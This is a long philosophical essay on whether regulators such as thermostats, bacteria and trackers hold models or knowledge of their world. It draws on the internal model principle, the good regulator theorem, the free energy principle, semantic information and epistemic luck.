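Engineers have a more careful version of the idea, called the internal model principle, which goes back to work by Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham in the 1970s. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states informally that a good controller incorporates a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track.

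Suppose a house loses 0.1 degrees an hour for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and each kilowatt of heating adds one degree an hour. Keeping the house at its target of 20°C takes 2 kW when it is 0°C outside and 3 kW when it is −10°C.

A proportional controller supplies heat in proportion to the error, say 1 kW for every degree below the target. The temperature T settles when the heat supplied equals the heat lost:

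20 − T = 0.1 × (T − outside temperature)

At 0°C outside, the house settles at 18.2°C, which is 1.8 degrees too low. At −10°C outside, it settles 2.7 degrees too low. The controller can never hold the house at 20°C in cold weather, because at 20°C it supplies no heat. Making it ten times as strong cuts the error at 0°C outside to 0.2 degrees. Wonham describes the same trade-off, in which feedback alone can shrink the final error, but only by reacting very strongly to small errors.

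An integral controller also keeps a stored number, in kilowatts, which it adds to the heat that the proportional rule would supply. The number rises by 0.3 kW an hour for every degree that the house is too cold and falls at the same rate for every degree that it is too warm. It settles only when the house is at exactly 20°C. The proportional rule then supplies no heat, so the stored number must equal the house's heat loss, which is 2 kW if it is 0°C outside and 3 kW if it is −10°C. The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but someone could work out the outdoor temperature from the stored number.

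The stored number meets the three conditions of the action-guidance definition. The heating depends on it, the house stays at 20°C, and 2 kW is enough because it is 0°C outside. If it were 10°C outside, a steady 2 kW would heat the house to 30°C. But the number would also be 2 kW if it were −5°C outside and guests gave off 0.5 kW. It tracks how much heating the house needs, whatever the reason. Calling it a record of the weather is our interpretation, which holds only as long as nothing else changes.

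One could also fit an outdoor thermometer and supply 0.1 kW for every degree by which the outside air is below 20°C. Conant and Ashby preferred this kind of control, which responds to the cause of a disturbance before any error occurs, and considered waiting for errors primitive and inferior. In their example, a cow's skin senses a blast of icy air, and its blood warms up without cooling first. But if someone leaves a window open and the house loses heat one and a half times as fast, the controller with the outdoor thermometer lets the house fall to 13.3°C when the outside air is at 0°C. The integral controller raises its stored number to 3 kW and brings the house back to 20°C. Wonham's principle is that a controller needs both feedback from the error and an internal model if regulation is to stay perfect when details of the system change.

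The controller has to model how the outside signal changes over time. If the weather stays constant, the rule is "stay as you are", and the stored number follows it whenever the error is zero. But if the outside temperature swings 10 degrees either side of its average every day, the house will swing about 0.7 degrees either side of the target. To remove the swing, the controller would need a part that goes through a 24-hour cycle on its own. Lecture notes from Purdue University prove the general result for linear systems and signals that don't die away: the error goes to zero if and only if the feedback loop is stable and contains the mathematical term that generates the signal.

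### What the principle assumes

Wonham also proves a version that uses only sets and functions, so it isn't limited to linear systems. For the house, its assumptions are:

- Stability: however the house and controller start out, they settle into a pattern that the weather alone determines.
- Perfect regulation: once they have settled, the error is exactly zero.
- Error feedback: while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
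- Detectability: someone who knew the system's rules and watched only the controller, for as long as they liked, could work out the state of the weather.

It follows that the controller's states change by a rule that copies the rule for the weather, and that no two states of the weather share a controller state. To prove the second part, suppose that two states of the weather did share a controller state. With no error, the controller's next state depends only on its present one, so it would go through the same sequence of states in both cases. But then nobody could tell the two states of the weather apart by watching the controller, which contradicts the last assumption.

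Detectability seems to assume much of what the theorem is meant to prove. Harwood defends it in *The Internal Model Principle* as a choice about how to label states. If the controller can never respond differently to two conditions, we can count them as one. But then the controller models only the differences it responds to, and a single weather state in the theorem covers all conditions that require the same amount of heating.

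The error feedback assumption is also demanding. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that many good controllers never stop responding to their surroundings, because if there is noise and the target is a range rather than a point, they have to keep correcting small disturbances. An ordinary thermostat does this all winter, so the principle doesn't show that it contains a model. Baltieri and colleagues find it even harder to justify the requirement that each state of the environment correspond to exactly one settled state of the whole system. Without that requirement, we can still prove that the controller models the whole settled system, including the house and the controller itself.

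They define a model as a map from the states of one system onto the states of another, usually simpler, one. Letting the first system change and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then letting the second system change. Some models in this sense are trivial. For example, the state of a house includes the position of the hands on its wall clock, and the hands follow their own rule, so the clock models the whole house. But the clock and the heating don't affect each other, so nobody could learn anything about the temperature from the clock.

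Baltieri and colleagues also prove that whenever a controller has the kind of model the principle describes, an observer can interpret it as a reasoner who keeps track of which states the world might be in. Oddly, this reasoner updates its view as time passes but never in response to what it observes, because the observations of a controller that is exactly on target contain no new information.

### Moving the controllers

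Flint's transplant test needs none of these assumptions, since we only have to move each controller and see how well it works. Suppose each has been running for a week in a house where it is 0°C outside, and we then install it in an identical house that is already at 20°C but has different weather.

The proportional controller scores zero because its heating depends only on the present temperature of the house, so it does exactly as well after the move as it would from a fresh start. The integral controller keeps its stored 2 kW after the move, whereas a fresh one starts with 0. The table shows the new house's largest deviation from 20°C.

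| Outside the new house | Fresh controller, storing 0 kW | Moved controller, storing 2 kW | Shortfall after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 0 | 1.3 degrees too warm | 1.3 |
| 10°C | 0.7 degrees too cold | 0.7 degrees too warm | 0 |
| 0°C | 1.3 degrees too cold | 0 | −1.3 |
| −10°C | 2.0 degrees too cold | 0.7 degrees too cold | −1.3 |

The average score is about −0.3, so a controller that has first adjusted to another place does better on average than a fresh one. A fresh controller's stored number is 0, which is right only if it is 20°C outside, so in winter it starts further off than a controller that has adjusted to a different cold place. If the manufacturer had set the number to 2 kW, the fresh and moved controllers would be identical and the score would be zero everywhere. Whatever the factory setting, the score would be close to zero if we waited a day before measuring, because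 both controllers would have corrected themselves. Flint's test is meant to detect commitment that a system can't easily undo, but an integral controller can undo nearly any adjustment it makes.

### A theorem that covers every good regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove with almost no assumptions that every good regulator has a model. To do so, they change what it means to have a model. An observer must be able to treat the system's states as beliefs about its environment, and these beliefs must change in a reasonable way as the system acts and receives sensor readings.

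Their agent has internal states *x*. One rule picks an action for each state, and another gives the next state once a sensor reading comes in. The environment has states *y*, and its own rule gives the next state and the sensor reading that result from each action. The whole set-up is deterministic and moves in steps. The observer chooses a good set G, which contains every pair (x, y) that counts as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is also a regulating set R that meets three requirements:

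- R contains at least one pair.
- If the agent and environment are in R now, they will be in R at the next step, and so they never leave it.
- Every pair in R is also in G.

We can simplify the thermostat from earlier so that it fits. At each step the room warms one degree if the boiler is on and cools one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the temperature and switches the boiler at the same limits as before. The good set contains every pair in which the room is between 19°C and 21°C. Starting from (on, 19), the pair changes to (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20), and then back to (on, 19). These four pairs form a regulating set.

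The belief map B(x) gives every environment state that R pairs with x, so B(on) is "19 or 20" and B(off) is "20 or 21". We can check whether these beliefs change reasonably by comparing them with those of a person who knows only that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees and that the boiler is on. She can infer that the room will next be at 20 or 21. If she then reads 21 on the thermometer, she knows that it is at 21. Virgo and colleagues allow her to forget some of this, so she may keep only the belief that it is at 20 or 21, which is B(off). The thermostat has just switched to "off", so its attributed belief changes as hers does. A belief map is consistent if, for every state and every reading, the attributed belief changes in a way that such a person's belief could.

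A second map, N(x), gives every environment state that G pairs with x, and stands for what the agent wants when it is in state x. For both states of the thermostat this is "19, 20 or 21". By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set R, if and only if B is consistent, B(x) is nonempty for at least one state x, and B(x) lies inside N(x) for every x. The last condition means the agent always believes its goal is met.

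The proof matches each requirement on R with one on the maps:

1. The system never leaves R if and only if, for every x and every y in B(x), the next environment state belongs to the belief attached to the agent's next state. This is what it means for B to be consistent.
2. R contains at least one pair if and only if B(x) is non-empty for some x.
3. R lies inside G if and only if B(x) lies inside N(x) for every x.

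The attributed beliefs can be false. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat in a room at 17°C, it switches to "off", but B(off) is still "20 or 21". The theorem's definition is also close to Moses's, in which an agent knows whatever is true in every situation where its local state is the same. If R supplies the possible situations, the agent knows exactly the facts that hold throughout B(x). Choosing R therefore affects how much the agent knows in the same way as choosing which runs to include.

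### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop is a good regulator too. It keeps the door open even though it has only one state and takes no actions. The theorem therefore lets an observer attribute beliefs to the doorstop. Its single state gives it a single belief, that the world is in one of the states in R, and this stays true because the world never leaves R. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. The model of the door might be very complicated, but nothing in the doorstop varies with it.

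Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective who searches for clues, talks to witnesses and rules out suspects until one is left. The detective's internal state depends on what has turned up so far and affects where to look next. In this case they expect the theorem's belief map to reflect what the detective really knows. Many animals and robots fall between the two, because they keep track of some things and rely on the world for the rest. Virgo and colleagues say that much about this difference remains to be worked out, and they don't give a measure of it.

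They also stress that an observer has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set to use, so a different observer could attribute different beliefs to the same machine. They still hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the machine, as Dennett did about the intentional stance. The theorem shows only that we can interpret a good regulator as having a model of its true environment. A simpler interpretation may be more useful, as it surely is for the doorstop.

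If we choose the largest possible regulating set, the theorem comes very close to Ramsey's account of the chicken. The largest R contains every pair from which the agent will always succeed. B(x) is then the set of all circumstances in which an agent that starts in state x will always succeed, which is the success condition of being in that state. The theorem needs so few assumptions because any behaviour that can succeed has circumstances in which it succeeds, and the theorem turns these into a belief. The theorem also has the same problem as success semantics, because the thermostat's belief will include that the boiler has fuel.

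### How much does the regulator share with the world?

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) measures how much a regulator has in common with what it regulates. It treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Suppose we record the temperature of a house every hour for a winter, once with the heating controlled and once with it off. The first record might be "20" over and over, which a very short program could print. The second would follow the weather and need a longer program. Ruffini calls the difference in length, second minus first, Δ, and counts the regulator as good if Δ is greater than zero.

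The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing its program would shorten the shortest description of the world's program. M is the number of bits saved. The main theorem gives the probability that a particular world and regulator produced the record:

probability ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

C is a constant that doesn't depend on the world or the regulator. The calculation assumes a prior in which each extra bit makes a program half as likely. Ruffini concludes that the better the regulation, the less likely the regulator is to share little information with the world. Unlike the internal model principle, this result doesn't require perfect regulation, and M can be large without the regulator copying the world's dynamics. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so in practice it has to be estimated with data compression.

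A thermostat makes it hard to read this as a fact about what regulators must contain. Suppose the record shows only whether the room was between 19°C and 21°C each hour. With the thermostat on, the answer is always yes. With it off, the record might take 1,000 bits to describe. If 200 bits are enough to describe the thermostat's rule, it can't share much more than 200 bits of information with anything, so M is about 800 bits less than Δ. The formula makes this extremely improbable, yet it happens in millions of homes with thermostats. Given only a long row of yeses, the assumption about short programs favors a world with hardly any weather. Anyone who already knows that the weather is complicated has no reason to accept that conclusion. Ruffini's measure also gives a high score to a house stuck at 177°C, for the same reason that entropy does.

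### From success to knowledge

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues does not distinguish a lucky guesser from someone who knows the way. A traveller might go left at a fork with no idea where the village is. The state "going left" succeeds only if the village is on the left, so under the theorem the traveller believes that it is, and this belief happens to be true. The theorem requires only that some starting situation leads to lasting success, and the traveller was in one.

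A stricter requirement would rule this out. Suppose the traveller must reach the village whichever side it is on, starting in the same state in both cases. No single road leads to both places, so the traveller has to act differently in each case, and something must make the difference before the fork. It could be a signpost, a map or a memory of what someone said. This is the useful part of Conant and Ashby's theorem again. It doesn't apply to the doorstop or the cellar's cooling unit, because the same behaviour works in every situation they face.

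The requirement still doesn't show that the difference has to be stored inside the system. The integral controller starts in the same state in both kinds of weather and ends up with different stored numbers. The proportional controller also supplies more heat when it is colder outside, but only because the house has become colder. It responds to the weather's effect on the room and keeps no record of it. *Homunculomorphisms • 2* (2016), a reply to Baez, separates whether a regulator has knowledge from whether that knowledge takes the form of a model. On the action-guidance definition, the proportional controller can know that the room is too cold without having a model of the weather that made it so.

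## Survival as the goal: the free energy principle and semantic information

Each account so far needs a source for the goal: the owner chooses the thermostat's temperature, an observer chooses the good set in the regulator theorem, and teleosemantic theories derive an animal's goals from its ancestors. Survival seems to need no such source, because a bacterium that can't find food falls apart whatever anyone thinks it is for. If the goal is to stay in existence, physics determines what counts as success. Virgo and colleagues mention that one way to do without the observer is to let the good set contain every state in which the system still exists.

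The best-known attempt to build on this idea is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. Roughly, it says that anything that keeps itself going behaves as if it held beliefs about its surroundings. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for self-organising AI, explains the appeal by calling the principle "not a goal or reward but a physical law".

### A boundary and a steady state

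Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, divide the world into four kinds of states. For a bacterium, they are roughly:

- External states, such as how much sugar the water contains.
- Sensory states, at the cell's surface, which the water affects.
- Active states, such as the protein filaments under the surface, which can affect the water in turn.
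- Internal states, which are the chemistry inside the cell.

The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket. The term comes from statistics, where a blanket is a set of variables that screens off two others. Anyone who knew the state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the outside by looking inside. With μ for internal states, η for external states and b for the blanket:

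p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

The principle also assumes a steady state. The bacterium keeps the same general organisation while energy flows through it, so over a long period each of its states has a stable probability. The surprisal of a state is −log₂ of its probability, so rare states have high surprisal. A system in a steady state tends to drift back towards probable states, like a marble in a bowl that someone keeps shaking.

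This drift determines the goal. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) equates lowering surprisal with raising value, because probable states are by definition the ones that attract the system. Nobody has to choose the goal, but this oddly implies that anything a system does for long enough becomes its goal. Someone who had been ill for twenty years would then have illness as a goal.

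### Free energy and belief

To work out the surprisal of a sensory state, one has to add up every external situation that could have produced it, which is usually impossible. Statisticians get round this with a quantity called variational free energy. Let q(η) be a belief, meaning a probability for each external state. Then, as Friston sets it out in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), free energy is surprisal plus a gap:

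F = −log₂ p(b) + D(q(η) ‖ p(η | b))

D measures how far the belief q(η) is from the correct probability of each external state given the blanket, p(η | b). It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than surprisal. F also equals the average, under q, of log₂ q(η) − log₂ p(η, b). This form is useful because it doesn't contain p(b), which would require summing p(η, b) over all external states.

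Suppose the water is sugary half the time, and a receptor on the bacterium is on 90% of the time in sugary water and 20% of the time in plain water. The receptor is on 55% of the time overall, so its surprisal when on is 0.86 bits. The correct inference when it is on is that the water is 82% likely to be sugary.

| Belief that the water is sugary, when the receptor is on | Gap | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
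| 82% | 0 | 0.86 bits |
| 50% | 0.37 bits | 1.24 bits |
| 1% | 2.36 bits | 3.22 bits |

Moving the belief towards 82% closes the gap, which corresponds to perception. Action can lower the surprisal itself. The surprisal is 1.15 bits when the receptor is off, and a bacterium can reduce it to 0.86 bits by swimming until the receptor comes on.

Friston and colleagues find the belief inside the bacterium by pairing each state of the blanket with an average internal state and a set of probabilities for the external states. If a certain chemical is on average plentiful inside the cell when the receptor is on, then plenty of that chemical stands for an 82% chance of sugar. This works only if different conclusions go with different average internal states. Virgo and colleagues see some similarity to their own belief map, but don't know whether there is an exact connection.

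Virgo and colleagues also take from Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris a distinction between being a model and having one. A fish's shape reflects the way water flows, so in a sense the fish is a model of water, but it has a model only if some of its states encode beliefs. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) uses the phrase "object-as-model" for the first idea. In Friston's theory, the steady-state probabilities themselves serve as the model, so anything that lasts is a model. Pairing internal states with beliefs is a further claim, and it is the one that matters for the action-guidance definition. A fish's shape is the same whichever way the current runs, so it can't guide which way the fish swims.

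### Do living things meet the conditions?

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of the blanket in this literature. The causal definition requires that the outside affect the inside only through the sensory states, and that the inside affect the outside only through the active states. The other definition is the statistical condition in the formula above. They constructed systems that meet each definition but not the other.

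Memory shows that a causal boundary can exist without the statistical condition holding. When a jay buries acorns and flies away, the forest still affects its brain only through its senses, so the causal boundary is intact. But the jay remembers where the acorns are, and nothing it currently sees reveals that place, so someone who knew the state of the blanket could still learn about the forest by looking inside the jay. The statistical condition rules this out, and therefore seems to exclude the kind of state we would most naturally call knowledge. One could take into account everything that has ever crossed the blanket, but that would be a different condition.

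Biehl and colleagues also gave counterexamples to Friston's original proof that free energy describes how such a system moves. For some systems that meet both definitions, no belief that depends only on their internal states gives the right motion. If the belief may also depend on the blanket, the result is true but trivial, because one can define the belief as the right conclusion. They did not say that the general idea was beyond repair, and they exempted work that assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

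Friston and colleagues replied that early versions had left some assumptions unstated. The principle applies only when both conditions hold and the blanket arises because each state is directly influenced by only some of the others. They also weakened their conclusion, claiming only that we can always read a system in a steady state as roughly minimising free energy on average, not that it actually does so.

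Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the principle's assumptions on the simplest systems that could satisfy them, with weak, linear influences and random noise. The assumptions held only for a very narrow range of settings, typically when the parts influenced each other equally strongly. Organisms and their surroundings rarely affect each other so evenly. They also objected to inferring a system's behaviour from its average change. Averaging over all the occasions when a system has a certain sensory state ignores how it got there, which affects what it will do next. They compare this with saying that animals on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, which, even if true, is little help in predicting what one animal will do at a given moment.

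In response, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that the earlier equations were ambiguous but argued that the critics had misinterpreted surprisal and free energy. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when limited connections produce a blanket in systems whose steady state follows a bell curve, and left for future work whether realistic systems meet those conditions. Simple systems may be a poor guide to organisms, but Aguilera and colleagues thought more complex ones were unlikely to do better, because stronger influences made the inside and outside harder to separate in their calculations, though only work on realistic models could settle this.

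The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a different objection in 2022. A blanket in a statistical model describes which variables help predict which others, and it need not correspond to a boundary in the world. For example, once we know the genes of a child's parents, knowing the grandparents' genes doesn't help us predict the child's. The parents are a blanket between the child and the grandparents, but they are not a physical boundary around the child. Friston and colleagues reply in effect that they define a "thing" as whatever has a blanket. That is consistent, but the world contains many blankets, and somebody has to pick out the ones that belong to organisms.

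### Too cheap a description?

Friston and colleagues apply the free energy principle to a mercury thermometer. The air temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury is sensory, its volume is active and the height of the column is internal. We can describe the column as responding to physical forces or as inferring the temperature of the air. In 2020, Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Bruineberg gave a similar account of the Watt governor, whose spinning balls control a steam valve. Van Gelder had used the governor as an example of a machine that represents nothing. If the governor's equations also describe an inferring system, it is hard to see what would not count as one.

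Critics still object to the generality of the free energy principle. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) presents an invented dialogue in which a critic complains that a principle covering everything "from bacteria to candle flames" can't be tested, and the defender answers that universality is no drawback. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which tries to connect the principle with a theory of consciousness, also reports that the principle's generality is the main criticism. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) repeats the strong version of the principle, in which a system keeps itself going by minimising free energy.

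Defenders of the free energy principle often compare it with Hamilton's principle in physics, which describes how things move by a single rule about their paths and which nobody rejects for being too general. *Forced Friends* (Radomski and Dołęga, 2024) examines whether the two principles are equivalent or merely analogous, and denies in its subtitle that free energy is the new Hamilton's principle. Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle on its own "just a theoretical exercise". They think it becomes useful when an engineer writes down a model of the world, including the states the system should end up in, and builds something that minimises free energy under that model. In that case, however, the engineer chooses the system's goal by specifying those states.

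### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, also start from survival, but ask what a system would lose if it knew less. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to go on existing. To measure it:

1. Choose a system, an environment and a length of time, and say how likely each starting situation is.
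2. Let everything run, and measure how well the system has lasted. They call this its viability.
3. Run it again after scrambling some of the match between the system and its environment.
4. Find the scrambling that destroys the most information while leaving viability unchanged. The information that remains is semantic.

A rock has almost no semantic information, because moving it to another field would not make it crumble sooner. Birds that have stored food for the winter have more, because more of them would starve within the year if we moved them to random places.

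Their worked example has five locations in a row, with food equally likely to be in any of them. An agent starts in location 3, knows where the food is and walks towards it. It can eat anything in its own location or the next one. Knowing which location has the food takes 2.32 bits. The table shows how often the agent would eat if, after scrambling, it could tell apart only some of the locations.

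| What the agent can still tell apart | Information kept | How often it eats |
|---|---|---|
| All five locations | 2.32 bits | Always |
| Location 1, location 5, and the middle three as a group | 1.37 bits | Always |
| The two ends as a group, and the middle three as a group | 0.97 bits | 80% |
| Nothing | 0 | 76% |

Food in any of the middle three locations is within reach from the start, so it makes no difference which of them has it. The agent therefore has 1.37 bits of semantic information, about 60% of the total. The method also assigns content to each state. An agent whose target is location 2 has the information that food is somewhere in the middle three, because knowing exactly where doesn't help to keep it alive.

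This resembles Ramsey's way of finding a belief's content, with survival replacing all other desires. It also gives Millikan's answer about the kimu, creatures that climb towards red things and so avoid the snorf. If scrambling preserved only the match between the kimu's brain state and the snorf, the kimu would be just as safe, so colour is not part of the state's content.

Information can also shorten survival. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would live longer if we scrambled its senses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat such harmful information as the counterpart of misrepresentation. Their measure is also asymmetric, as knowledge should be. The bacterium has semantic information about the liquid around it, but the liquid has none about the bacterium, even though each carries the same number of bits about the other. Because the measure depends on future survival and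 not on history, Swampman's lack of a past doesn't matter. If scrambling what he can tell about a town would make him starve sooner, he has semantic information about the town.

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a simulated forager. The forager moves at a constant speed, burns fuel from a tank and heads for any food it detects, but noise in its sensor makes it set off at the wrong angle. It can detect food four times as far away as it can reach. It lives in a square 100 times as wide as its reach, with about 1,000 items of food that each fill a tenth of the tank. Sowinski and colleagues started the forager with half a tank and timed its survival 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

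Small errors in direction hardly mattered, because a forager that set off slightly wrong still passed close enough to collect the food. It could begin to miss when the error exceeded about 14.5 degrees, which corresponds to 3.6 bits of information for each item detected. The forager's lifetime dropped sharply below that level of information and barely increased above it. With a good sensor, it lasted about 15 times as long as a full tank would. With a sensor that gave no information about direction, it lived on its initial half tank and whatever food it bumped into, and lasted about 0.83 times as long as a full tank would. The threshold stayed the same when the forager moved at a different speed or wandered at random between meals.

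The method still leaves choices to the scientist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by low entropy, meaning that the system stays within a small range of states. They acknowledge that the scientist picks this measure, and that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a human who turned into a rhinoceros could still count as surviving. Defining viability by the states in which an organism is alive would require listing those states, which nobody can do even for a bacterium. They defend their choice because it applies to any physical system and because a system must usually exist to achieve anything else. The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary, how long we wait and which starting situations we include. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making these choices to maximize semantic information, which might also identify the agents in a physical system without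 anyone specifying them first.

### A flame, a bacterium and a machine

A candle flame sustains itself because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. On a loose reading of the free energy principle, the gas in the flame has beliefs about the room. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method, the flame has almost no semantic information, because flames moved to other candles of the same kind would burn for just as long. They say the same about hurricanes, provided that the new surroundings also have a warm ocean and cool air. The result depends on which surroundings are considered. If these included rooms without oxygen, some flames would be moved there and go out, so a flame would have some semantic information about the air just by being lit.

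Both theories suit a bacterium that swims towards food. Under the free energy principle, the bacterium has beliefs about the sugar around it, at least if it meets the principle's conditions. The theory of semantic information also lets us measure how much the bacterium's sensing contributes to its survival, since scrambling its senses would make it starve sooner.

Suppose the robot vacuum, whose floor plan marks the stairs, also records which rooms get dirtiest. If we scrambled the mark for the stairs, the vacuum would fall and break, so that mark carries semantic information. Scrambling the dirt record would make it clean the wrong rooms, but it would last just as long. On this measure, the vacuum knows about the stairs but not about the dirt, even though its makers built it to find dirt. The thermostat doesn't even know the temperature on this measure, because a wrong reading wouldn't damage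 it even if the house froze.

We could reply that a good record of dirt does help the vacuum last over ten years, because owners throw away useless ones. But this brings back the owner's goals, and it would also imply that a vase has knowledge if it lasts because somebody likes it. Animals raise the same problem. Pacific salmon swim back to their home river, spawn and die. Knowing the way guides their action as well as any knowledge could, but it does nothing to keep them alive.

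One could build machines for which the two goals coincide. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* describes small processing units that use energy to process data and gain energy by processing it efficiently. A unit that runs out of energy dissolves. The units are not instructed to minimise free energy, but those that fail to do so disappear. What a unit learns about its data therefore helps it survive, but only because a designer decided what units would gain energy for.

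## Actions that succeed by luck

A system can reach its goal by accident, whether the goal comes from its owner or from the need to survive. On the simplest reading of "because", the traveller who goes left at the fork without knowing the way and still arrives meets all three conditions of the action-guidance definition, since the same steps would have failed if the village had been on the right.

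### The road to Larissa

In W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation of Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares a man who knows the way to the town of Larissa with one who has never been there but has the right opinion about the road. He says either could lead other people there equally well. Meno suggests that the man with knowledge will always find the way, and the other only sometimes. Socrates replies that a man can't go wrong as long as his opinion is right. Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than right opinion.

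Socrates answers with a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues ran away unless someone tied them up. True opinions are useful while they stay, but they tend to slip away until a person ties them down by working out why they are true, which turns them into lasting knowledge. Socrates calls this account a conjecture, though he claims to know that knowledge and right opinion differ. Antognazza (2020), in *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief*, takes this to show that some knowledge is more basic than true belief with an explanation attached, because Socrates knows of the difference without being able to explain it.

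Tying an opinion down helps over time, but it adds nothing to a single trip if the opinion lasts until the traveller arrives. An example from Timothy Williamson suggests why the opinion might not last. *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (Logins 2021) quotes his case of a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, at growing risk of discovery, because he knew when he went in that there was a diamond there. If someone had instead told him it was under the bed, when it was really in a drawer, he would still have had a true belief that there was a diamond in the house, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed. The burglar is therefore more likely to search all night if he knows there is a diamond than if he merely has a true belief that there is one. In the same way, a traveller with a lucky opinion might turn back where the road to Larissa bends the wrong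 way.

Critics think that belief can do this work by itself. Logins discusses three of their objections:

- P. D. Magnus and Jonathan Cohen propose that what explains the search is a belief that will survive scrutiny. Logins replies that if this means a stubborn belief, many people who know things are not stubborn. If it means a belief that stays true and secure whatever turns up, it sounds like knowledge under another name.
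- Bernard Molyneux points out that the burglar would search just as long if someone had removed the diamond shortly before he arrived. Logins accepts this, but says that knowledge only has to explain some searches, not all of them.
- Jens Kipper argues that a belief which lasts through the night goes with an all-night search more closely than knowledge does. Logins answers that Williamson asked what it was about the burglar on entering the house that led to the search. Something that merely accompanies an action needn't cause it. A person may digest lunch all the while they walk around an office, but the digestion doesn't make them walk.

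Even if Logins is right, the burglar example is about persistence, not success. Molyneux's burglar persists all night and finds nothing, while a stubborn burglar with a lucky tip finds the diamond.

Williamson's *Where Did It Come From?* (2022) also describes knowledge in a way that identifies more exactly where the luck occurs. On this account, someone has knowledge when their belief fits the world because everything went well in the process that led to it, rather than by chance. Similarly, someone acts intentionally when the world comes to fit their aim because everything went well in the process that followed. The action-guidance definition misses any luck in the process that led to the state that guides the action.

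John Hyman disagrees with Williamson about what kind of thing knowledge is. *The road to Larissa* (Hyman, 2010) argues that nobody can solve Meno's puzzle while thinking of knowledge as a kind of belief. Hyman takes knowledge to be an ability to be guided by facts. Buckareff (2016), in a review of Hyman's *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, reports that Hyman uses this account to explain why knowledge is the better guide. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, quotes Hyman's definition: a person knows that something is so if and only if that fact can be the person's reason for doing, believing, wanting or doubting something.

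Hyman applies this to a man who watches the Wimbledon final on television and sees John McEnroe beat Jimmy Connors. The man concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion, and that his own brother, who bet on McEnroe, has won £100. The cameras have failed and the channel is showing last year's final, but McEnroe is winning again while the recording plays. The man's belief that McEnroe is champion is true, and he has good reason for it. If he learned about the recording, he would explain his conclusion about his brother by saying that he *believed* McEnroe was champion, not that McEnroe *was* champion. Hyman concludes that the fact that McEnroe was champion could not be the man's reason, so the man didn't know it.

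A different kind of case is harder for Hyman. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* describes Henry, who stops beside a country road and points out a barn to his son. The barn is real, but the locals have secretly replaced almost every other barn in the county with a papier-mâché fake, and Henry would have been fooled by any of them. Many philosophers deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn. But if he ran into it to escape the rain, the fact that it was a barn would seem to guide him. *Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason That P?* (2014) argues that a person can act on a fact without knowing it when the fact helped to cause the belief. *Knowledgeably responding to reasons* defends Jennifer Hornsby's claim that acting on a fact does require knowing it, against objections based on modified versions of the barn case.

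Hyman's definition can't be applied directly to a thermostat or a satellite tracker, because they have no reasons in the ordinary sense. But the idea of guidance does carry over. If a fact guides an action, the action should be different when the fact is different.

### A test for luck

An action can succeed through different kinds of luck. Someone who tosses a coin at the fork and arrives in Larissa was lucky to choose the right road. The television viewer was lucky that his belief was true, as in the cases that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. A clockwork cart with a bent axle always turns left, so if somebody sets it down at a fork where Larissa is on the left, the luck lies in where it was placed.

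Philosophers have proposed two conditions that help to exclude such cases. A belief is safe, as Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, roughly defines it, if the person couldn't easily have been wrong in forming it. Robert Nozick's older condition, sensitivity, requires roughly that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. In terms of action, they become a test with two parts:

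1. Persistence: the system succeeds in most of a range of nearby situations.
2. Responsiveness: the system's action changes when the fact changes, and does so more often than when the fact stays the same.

The coin-tosser's success is not persistent, since half of all tosses would lead the wrong way. The cart succeeds every time at its own fork, but it would still turn left if Larissa were on the right. The viewer would have congratulated his brother even if Connors had been winning the real match.

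To measure persistence, multiply the probability p(w) of each situation by the system's chance of success in it, s(w), and add up the results:

success rate = p(w₁) × s(w₁) + … + p(wₙ) × s(wₙ)

Suppose the satellite in the tracker example is equally likely to be in any of ten positions. One tracker picks a position at random. Another always aims at position 3. A third listens first and aims correctly 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine positions. We can measure responsiveness by running each tracker twice and seeing how often its aim differs between the runs.

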